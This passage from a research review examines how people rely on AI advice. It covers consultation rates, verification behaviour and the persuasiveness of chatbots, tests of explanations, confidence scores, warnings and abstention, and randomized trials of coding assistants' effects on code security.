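When an AI displays a single label or number, a researcher can compare it with the person's final answer. A conversation is harder to score because it may not contain a single recommendation. The person decides whether to ask and what to mention, and the reply may contain several claims, some right and some wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the reply may also be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

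Researchers can deal with this by measuring each step separately. Suppose a person writes down initial answers to 100 questions. She then consults a chatbot about 80 of them, and it recommends a different answer in 30 of those conversations. She adopts its recommendation in 15 of the 30. Her consultation rate is 80%, her switch fraction is 50%, and she changed 15% of all her answers on the chatbot's advice. Researchers couldn't tell from the last figure alone whether she rarely consulted the chatbot, rarely received a different answer from it, or often rejected its advice.

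### Whether people consult the chatbot

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often participants consulted an AI in two of its five experiments. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, chosen because a language model was likely to get them wrong. With nothing at stake, participants consulted the AI on an average of 5.44 of the six questions in one experiment and 5.27 in the other. When correct answers earned money and wrong ones cost money, the averages were 4.93 and 4.53.

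Participants could also answer "I don't know". In one experiment they did so 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Forcing everyone to answer would have hidden this effect. The drop didn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI, because in the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically and the rate still fell from 35% to 1%.

The consultation rate doesn't show whether people followed the advice, and people probably ask more often about questions they find hard. So researchers should randomize access to the chatbot and compare the assigned groups, as with any optional advice.

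### What the chatbot recommended and what people adopted

Transcripts show what advice a person received. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used them in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* to find out why people using chatbots did much worse than the same models did alone.

The 1,298 UK participants read medical scenarios written as if they were happening to the reader at home. For each one, they chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they normally would. Most of the control group used search engines or went straight to trusted websites such as the NHS's. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios,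 and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34% of chatbot users named one, then about 48% of the control group did.

The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared:

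| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model's replies in conversation with a user | about 69% |
| The user's final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points were lost before the user had a correct suggestion to accept. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users gave only part of the necessary information in their opening message. Seven of those 16 mentioned further symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

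The larger loss, at least 34 points, came after a relevant condition appeared on the screen. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. This looks more like trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones than a refusal to take advice. But the researchers did not record users' initial answers, so they can't rule out that some of the conditions users named were their own ideas.

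Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to list every condition in a reply, so a condition that the chatbot mentioned only to rule it out could count as a suggestion. It would be better to code separately what the chatbot mentioned, what it recommended and what the person adopted. The scoring also favoured long lists, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to be correct. People named 1.33 conditions on average, and if the models named more when they answered alone, part of the gap between their scores and the models' comes from the length of the lists.

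The researchers collected these data in 2024. Newer models would probably give better replies, but that would not necessarily help users choose among them. Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by having a language model play the patient, because simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

### Whether people check the answer

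Self-reports of checking are unreliable. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified a chatbot's output completely, yet accepted its summaries uncritically.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) instead used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. For example, the chatbot might name Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use another AI.

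Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Only about 1% of the ordinary pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links.

Opening more ordinary pages did not predict accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more of them than usual. People who seek a second AI's opinion may therefore differ from others in ways that make them more accurate. The extension could also have affected the results, because people may check more when they know researchers are recording their browsing.

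Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis and friendly phrases added. Warmth did not significantly change how often people checked. With the warm chatbot, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high, and the odds of agreeing with a correct answer were an estimated 1.9 times as high. The researchers emphasise the result for wrong answers because the effect for correct answers was not quite significant. But warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

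*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recommends measuring skepticism, verification and reliance separately. A person may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. The number of pages someone opens measures only attempted verification. To measure successful verification, researchers have to establish whether the person found the mistake. All 18 studies in the paper's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism.

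The review by Blanchard and colleagues concerns chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Customers might reasonably assume that a company has checked what its chatbot tells them, and so check less themselves. The reviewers found little direct evidence on whether they do, and field studies are rare. An experimenter could test this by showing participants the same wrong answer with and without a company's name and recording who opens the company's policy page.

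Researchers can use other traces to study how people work with a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and others in which 77 people did quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot that gave some false information. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task first.

### Giving the chatbot a fixed position

Researchers can make a chatbot give a single recommendation by telling it which answer to argue for. Participants can still ask it anything, but the researchers know in advance whether its advice will be right.

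Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer in all, two or none of them, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's initial answer, so the share of people it persuaded is a switch fraction.

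The experiments changed one or more conditions at a time:

- Experiment 1 told 123 students the correct answer after each conversation.
- Experiment 2 gave 128 students no such feedback.
- Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or none, and to a conversation or a static hint that simply stated an answer.
- Experiment 4 gave feedback to everyone and compared a chatbot with human advisers, using 263 decision-makers recruited online.

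The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the final question:

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: static hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: static hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
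| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable. In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the correctly answered question the participant was most confident about, and the adviser was always wrong. In Experiment 4, participants were again confident, but the adviser was right about half the time.

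Jones and colleagues estimated how many people would have switched by chance. They assumed that people guess in a way that makes the probability of switching (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is a person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, someone with a confidence of 0.2 would switch by chance 40% of the time, and someone with a confidence of 0.95 would do so 2.5% of the time.

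Conversation was much more persuasive than a hint, at 42% against 17% across all conditions of Experiment 3. The chatbot also persuaded more people than the human advisers did. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before either had a track record, the chatbot persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for the humans. However, the human advisers were not experts, and they had to argue for whatever answer the researchers assigned, which 48% of the time was not the one they had first chosen.

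A chatbot may not defend the position it is assigned. After two of the researchers coded a sample of conversations by hand to check their agreement with each other, a language model coded all 3,563. The chatbots gave up their assigned position in 4% of conversations, almost always when it was false. When a chatbot disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% if it gave up. Without the transcripts, a participant who kept a correct answer because the chatbot conceded would seem to have resisted bad advice.

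### Why feedback decided whether people adjusted

People who received feedback relied less on a chatbot that had been wrong, but without feedback, even four wrong answers in a row made no significant difference to reliance. The same pattern appeared in Experiment 3, which assigned feedback at random, so differences between the students in the first two experiments can't explain it.

The choice of questions helps to explain why. The first four conversations covered two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two that she had answered confidently but incorrectly. An adviser that was always right agreed with her on the first pair and disagreed on the second, while one that was always wrong did the reverse, so either adviser agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. Unless someone revealed the correct answers, she could tell which kind of adviser she had only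 from the quality of its arguments.

Students noticed some of the bad arguments. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, the chatbot that was always right persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, and the one that was always wrong persuaded 53%. But those who had resisted false arguments were no more cautious on the final question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

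This design probably makes learning without feedback harder than it often is in everyday life. On familiar subjects, most of a person's confident beliefs are true, so they can recognize an unreliable AI when it keeps contradicting them. But people often consult chatbots about unfamiliar subjects, where this clue is weak. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that chatbots were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth if participants were 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive if they were 50% confident.

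Feedback showing that an adviser is usually right also makes people more likely to accept its next mistake. In Experiment 3, 67% of people who had been shown four times that the chatbot was right then gave up a correct answer after discussing it with the chatbot, compared with 38% of those who had received equally good advice but no feedback.

Track record had a similar effect with static hints when people received feedback. This suggests that people mainly learned how well the adviser's answers predicted the truth, and that conversation separately made the advice more persuasive. Trust also seemed to start high and fall after errors, since a perfect record raised reliance on the chatbot only slightly above its level in the first conversation of Experiment 4.

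Feedback does not remove reliance on wrong advice. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half the participants a bonus for correct answers and immediate feedback. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that these participants rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Because they received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped.

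### Reliance over weeks of use

How people rely on an assistant during five short conversations in one afternoon is a poor guide to how they rely on it after months of use. Over that time, they may learn which questions it handles badly, or get used to it and stop checking its answers. Feedback on real decisions also comes late and is often ambiguous, since a job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice.

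The longer studies so far measure other things. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up was two weeks later, and the figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. These are self-reports after a single conversation, and some people may have done what they already intended to do.

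Personal advice also has no ground truth, but researchers can vary the quality of the reasons given for it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers measured willingness to consult by asking participants, before and after, whether they would choose an AI or a person to discuss personal issues with. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on giving up AI assistants. A follow-up survey two weeks after the main study recorded messages, sessions and time spent. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three waves and inferred a shift towards reliance from their use of AI and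 their confidence. None of these measures shows whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice.

A researcher could let people use an assistant normally for several weeks and occasionally add a question with a known answer, recording each person's initial answer, the advice, any checking and the final answer. The researcher would tell some participants, chosen at random, the correct answers soon afterwards. The test questions would have to be infrequent, because having to commit to an answer before every conversation could change how people use the assistant.

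## Testing whether a change to the advice improves reliance

Designers try to improve reliance by adding explanations, confidence scores, warnings or pauses to an AI's advice. To test such a change, a researcher randomly assigns people to the original or the changed version. If the change makes people follow both correct and wrong advice less often, it will look like a success when the researcher reports only over-reliance, which is following wrong advice.

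The person in the 100-case table initially disagreed with 25 correct pieces of advice and 15 wrong ones, and she followed 40% of each. Three invented changes could affect her results like this:

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct final answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original advice | 10 of 25 (40%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 64 |
| A warning makes her follow less advice | 5 of 25 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 62 |
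| A persuasive display makes her follow more | 15 of 25 (60%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 66 |
| A useful clue helps her choose | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 72 |

The warning halves her over-reliance, but she gets two more cases wrong. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because the persuasive display raises it even though she is no better at judging the advice. Her accuracy rises only because the AI is more accurate than she is. A study therefore needs to report together how much correct advice people followed, how much wrong advice they followed, and how accurate their final answers were.

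### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues' experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, is a good test because people and the AI were about equally accurate. When they disagreed, the AI alone was right about as often as the person alone, so people couldn't raise their accuracy by following correct and incorrect advice more often by the same amount. About 100 crowdworkers per condition judged 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 law school admission questions. Reviewers earned five cents for each correct decision and an extra bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so nobody could get the extra bonus by copying it.

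On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted. On these reviews and the law school questions, such explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations mainly changed how often people agreed with the AI. Replacing the AI's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews.

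The researchers also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which explanations also added little. The surgeons' accuracy on 25 brain scans was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a visual explanation was added. The last increase was not significant, and it could have come from practice, since the surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence.

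Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations fail to reduce over-reliance when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, but on harder ones they reduced it. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

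A fall in over-reliance doesn't establish that people became better at judging advice. The proposed mechanism still gives some reason to expect that they did here, because people can check whether a route through a maze works. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but a reader can't tell from them alone whether its answer is right.

### Showing more of the AI's working

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they see an AI's verdict on each type of information as well as its combined verdict. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers randomly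 varied whether people also saw the two separate verdicts and whether they saw written explanations.

| Display | Agreed with correct advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

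The fullest display produced the highest accuracy, which the researchers call "appropriate reliance". But agreement with correct and wrong advice rose by similar amounts, so people mostly followed the AI more often. The experiment recorded no initial answers, so d′ is calculated over all cases. It is about 0.31 with the simplest display and 0.38 with the fullest, a negligible difference. Even with the fullest display, people were less accurate than the AI alone.

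Explanations significantly raised accuracy, while the effect of the separate verdicts fell just short of significance. Explanations increased agreement with correct advice by about five points and with wrong advice by about two. The difference between these effects was not significant, so the result does not establish that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. The evidence on wrong advice is also fairly thin, because the AI had misjudged only 16 of the 64 cars in the pool.

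When the two separate verdicts matched, showing them raised agreement with correct advice from 71% to 80% and with wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. People apparently took the match as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that a match was unrelated to accuracy. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them had almost no effect. In a real system, a conflict might be a useful sign of error, but this experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it, because conflicts were uninformative here and nobody received feedback.

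### When a new format changes the advice

An explanation format is hard to judge if it also changes the AI's answers, as it did in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

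Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than unaided radiologists and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors.

The figures for wrong advice don't support this conclusion very well. Radiologists' answers matched 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the wrong plain ones, depending on whether any accompanying explanation was correct. GPT-4 was also right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. That extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

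When the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, though it did in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But that adjustment can't fully solve the problem, because the formats failed on different patients, and some wrong diagnoses are harder to reject than others.

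With the list of five, radiologists agreed with the top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, which suggests this format made discrimination worse. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a long list seems complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The comparison has the same weakness, since the top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. A cleaner trial would keep the diagnoses identical and vary only the text around them.

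### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing adds steps that make people think before they accept advice, such as a wait before the AI's explanation appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in 2021. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that it reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones, as the warning did in the invented example. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a researcher relying on satisfaction ratings could have chosen the wrong design.

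Srinivasan and Thomason instead slowed people down only when they seemed too trusting. Participants made 30 decisions with an AI, learned the correct answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds between seeing the next recommendation and answering. The wait reduced over-reliance at those moments and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

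The researchers also tried matching explanations to trust. People with low trust saw reasons to accept the advice, and people with high trust saw reasons to doubt it. In one experiment, 60 people answered school science questions with help from a Llama 3.1 language model:

| At moments of low or high trust | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected (low trust) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
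| Wrong advice followed (high trust) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of the two error rates (low and high trust together) | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy (low and high trust together) | 58.4% | 67.8% |

If people follow a share H of correct advice and a share F of wrong advice, their error rates sum to (1 − H) + F. This sum falls only if the gap between H and F grows. The gap grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so people became better at choosing which advice to follow.

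The evidence is still preliminary because each group had only 30 people and the results cover low-trust moments, which arose after random assignment. The explanations can affect later trust, so these moments may involve different kinds of people and questions in the two groups. Designers would also need to estimate how much a user trusts the product, and the researchers' best estimate from behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. Always showing supporting explanations is not a safe substitute, since it made doctors less accurate in another of the researchers' experiments.

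### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score can help people choose which advice to doubt if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this tendency with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

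In the experiment, 110 people watched short animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score and could revise their own answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs, chosen at random, and learned the correct answer each time.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Theoretical best |
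|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The last column applies the researchers' formula to someone who has a 55% chance of being right on every trial. She follows the AI whenever its confidence score indicates that it is more likely to be right than she is. Real people can exceed the figure in this column if they know when they are guessing.

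With the better confidence scores, people's final accuracy was well above both their own initial accuracy and the AI's. Following more advice indiscriminately can't produce that result, so it is strong evidence that people were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. People also did better with the 55% accurate AI than with more accurate ones whose confidence scores were less informative. But scores with an AUC of 0.99 nearly reveal when the AI is wrong, and many real models have a much lower AUC. The feedback probably also helped people learn what the scores meant.

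Qazi's team tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians randomly assigned to the warning system saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

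The nudge added information as well as changing how the advice was presented. Its ratings and traffic lights were based on three other language models' average judgment, which the control group never saw. The benefit may therefore have come from this second opinion rather than from prompting physicians to think harder. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same ratings in plain text, without the traffic light. They could also show a group only the benchmark figure to test whether it helped.

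As in the team's earlier trial, the overall score combines cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. Red lights may have helped physicians reject flawed advice, but green lights may also have led them to accept more sound advice. The result therefore doesn't establish how much the nudge changed physicians' ability to distinguish between the two.

Deliberate errors may also make this kind of warning look more effective than it would be in practice. Another model can often spot a mistake that researchers have planted in ChatGPT's advice, but it may miss one that ChatGPT makes on its own, because language models tend to get some of the same things wrong.

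### Withholding advice

Some AI systems abstain from giving advice on certain cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects people's response to the advice they do receive. In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, each with two equally good options and several worse ones. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial, and received no advice on two of the middle four decisions.

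On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance switched after 53.3% of recommendations if the AI had earlier abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else switched after 68.1% of recommendations if the AI had abstained and 73.4% if it had not, a difference that was not significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the 15-point increase to a lower mental burden, but they estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points.

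All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the results can show a change in participants' willingness to follow advice but not in their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. The self-described experts might have become just as willing to follow wrong advice. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system would usually abstain when its confidence was low.

If an AI gives no advice on cases where it is uncertain, people's decisions could improve because they see fewer wrong answers, without any change in how they judge advice. Those cases would also drop out of the calculation of over-reliance. Researchers testing such a system should therefore score final decisions on every case, including those without advice, since people deciding alone may do worse on those cases than they would have with imperfect advice.

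## Trials of coding assistants and the security of code

A coding assistant suggests code as a programmer types or writes it on request, and the programmer can accept the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Accepting it is a form of reliance, but many different programs can do the same job, so there is no single right answer to compare with the programmer's code. A suggestion can also be right in one respect and wrong in another. For example, code that logs users in correctly may store their passwords in a form that a thief could read. The programmer will see that the login works, but may never notice the flaw.

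Researchers therefore score the finished program and separately measure how much of it came from the AI. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) counted how often participants copied the assistant's output and measured how far each submitted answer differed from it. Counting only copies understates reliance, because someone can read a suggestion and then type their own version of it. Among participants with the assistant, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything it had written.

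### How researchers score security

Researchers first choose tasks that tend to lead to known mistakes, often ones listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. This choice limits what a study can find, since a database task, for example, does not test how people manage memory.

Experts can then read the programs for flaws, or automated analysers can scan them for suspicious patterns. Researchers can also attack the programs as they run, for example with a fuzzer, which feeds a program random inputs until something breaks. A successful attack proves that a flaw is real, but a program may still be unsafe if every attack fails.

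Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found that analysers raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws. Fuzzing undercounted flaws because a crash hid any that came later in the program. Three of the researchers instead spent 66 person-hours reading all 58 submissions together, without knowing which group each came from. Ordinary tests could not replace this review. One participant submitted a function identical to a suggestion from the assistant, and it passed the basic tests despite three weaknesses, one of which could let a long piece of text overwrite other data in memory.

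### Five security tasks with an early assistant

Perry and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to use codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours to complete six short tasks, which they knew were about security. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague.

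| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI | Insecure with AI | Insecure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

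The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to judge, often because the code didn't run.

People with the assistant wrote fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. One participant asked it for a function to sign messages, fixed an error that stopped the code from running, and wrote tests. The code passed them and the participant submitted it, but it was insecure. On the folder task, the assistant's code typically checked that a file's path began with the right folder name, but not whether a link inside that folder led outside it.

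On the C task, the AI group's 21% rate of secure programs is misleading because none of those programs was also fully correct. Each one left out the required commas, printed the number instead of returning it, or didn't work.

The paper's overall evidence of harm is weaker than its reputation. Across all five tasks, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant (odds ratio 0.53), but the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 1.02. In the researchers' adjusted analysis of each task, no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

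The database results also differ between the paper's text and its table. In the text, 7% of unaided participants wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands that the database then carries out, and the difference from the AI group's 36% is described as significant (p = 0.041). The table puts the unaided figure at 21%, and the percentages add up to about 100% only with that figure. The unaided group had 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three. With three, the result is no longer significant.

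### Flaws per person, per function and per line

Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They randomly assigned 58 participants, nearly all students, to write a shopping-list program in C with or without an assistant that suggested code in the editor as they typed. The assistant was based on code-cushman-001, another early OpenAI model. Participants had two weeks to complete 11 functions.

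The comparison between the groups depends on whether severe flaws are counted per participant, per function or per line of code. For functions that compiled (that the computer could turn into a runnable program), the paper's results for each function add up to 306 severe flaws without AI and 443 with it, though its printed totals are 290 and 451. The summed figures work out to 10.6 per participant without AI and 15.3 with it, an increase of about 45%. But participants with the assistant also completed more functions, so their rate per function was only 8% higher, at 1.96 compared with 1.81. They had fewer severe flaws per line of code, by as much as 22% in functions that passed the tests.

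Part of the difference per function arose because people with the assistant completed more of the functions that everyone tended to get wrong. If each of the 11 functions counts equally, the rates are 1.82 without AI and 1.85 with it. The rate per line can mislead for a different reason: if an assistant takes 20 lines to do what a person does in 10, the rate halves even though the number of flaws is the same.

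The researchers tested whether they could rule out that the assistant increased severe flaws per line of code by more than 10%. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that passed the tests narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The paper's conclusion that AI adds no more than 10% therefore applies to flaws per line, not to the number of flaws each person produced.

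A coding assistant can increase the number of insecure working programs without changing the share of working programs that are insecure. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked professional developers to connect an application to a user's Gmail account. With GitHub Copilot, 20 of 22 produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of these programs was fully secure, so the share with security flaws was 100% in both groups, but Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that someone might put into use.

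### Why the two early studies disagree

Participants' experience does not explain the difference in results well, because both studies relied mainly on students. The programming language may matter more, since Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one task in C.

The tasks also differed. Encrypting text securely depends on a few decisions, such as which cipher to use, and one bad suggestion from an assistant can make the whole answer insecure. The shopping list required many small checks that people often forgot with or without help. In the AI group's code, 36% of the flaws came from the assistant's suggestions and 63% from the participants, who had written 60% of the lines, so the assistant's code had about as many flaws per line as theirs.

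Different scoring methods widened the gap between the two studies' results. Perry and colleagues graded whole answers, so one serious mistake made an answer insecure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted every flaw and divided by the amount of code. The studies also used different models, interfaces and time limits, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Both results are imprecise enough that they may be compatible.

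As Sandoval and colleagues note, an earlier test of Copilot alone found security flaws in about 40% of its suggestions in risky situations, but that test couldn't show which suggestions programmers would accept.

### Studies of newer assistants

Few controlled studies have tested how newer assistants affect code security, and their results are mixed. The largest discussed here, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), compared 159 developers, mostly freelancers, who built part of a web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Two researchers checked each program for five kinds of flaw and gave it a point for each kind it avoided.

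Among working programs, the average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not significant. However, passwords were insecure in about 19% of programs written with Gemini, compared with 40% of those written without AI. Around 95% of programs in both groups let an attacker trick a user's browser into sending unwanted requests.

These comparisons are more open to bias than those in a randomized trial. Jost and colleagues do not describe the assignment as random, and they removed 30 people for breaking the rules on AI use. They then left out programs that didn't work, which were 12 of the 53 in the free Gemini group and 3 of the 53 in the paid group.

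Mousavi and colleagues used a stronger design, in which each of 44 developers completed one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different one without it, with the order and the use of Copilot balanced at random. Copilot made no significant difference to security, but no program was fully secure, so that measure could not have shown harm. Counts of individual flaws were more informative, and they were also similar with and without Copilot. On a task about secure connections, for example, 19 of 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it failed to require a safe version of the security protocol.

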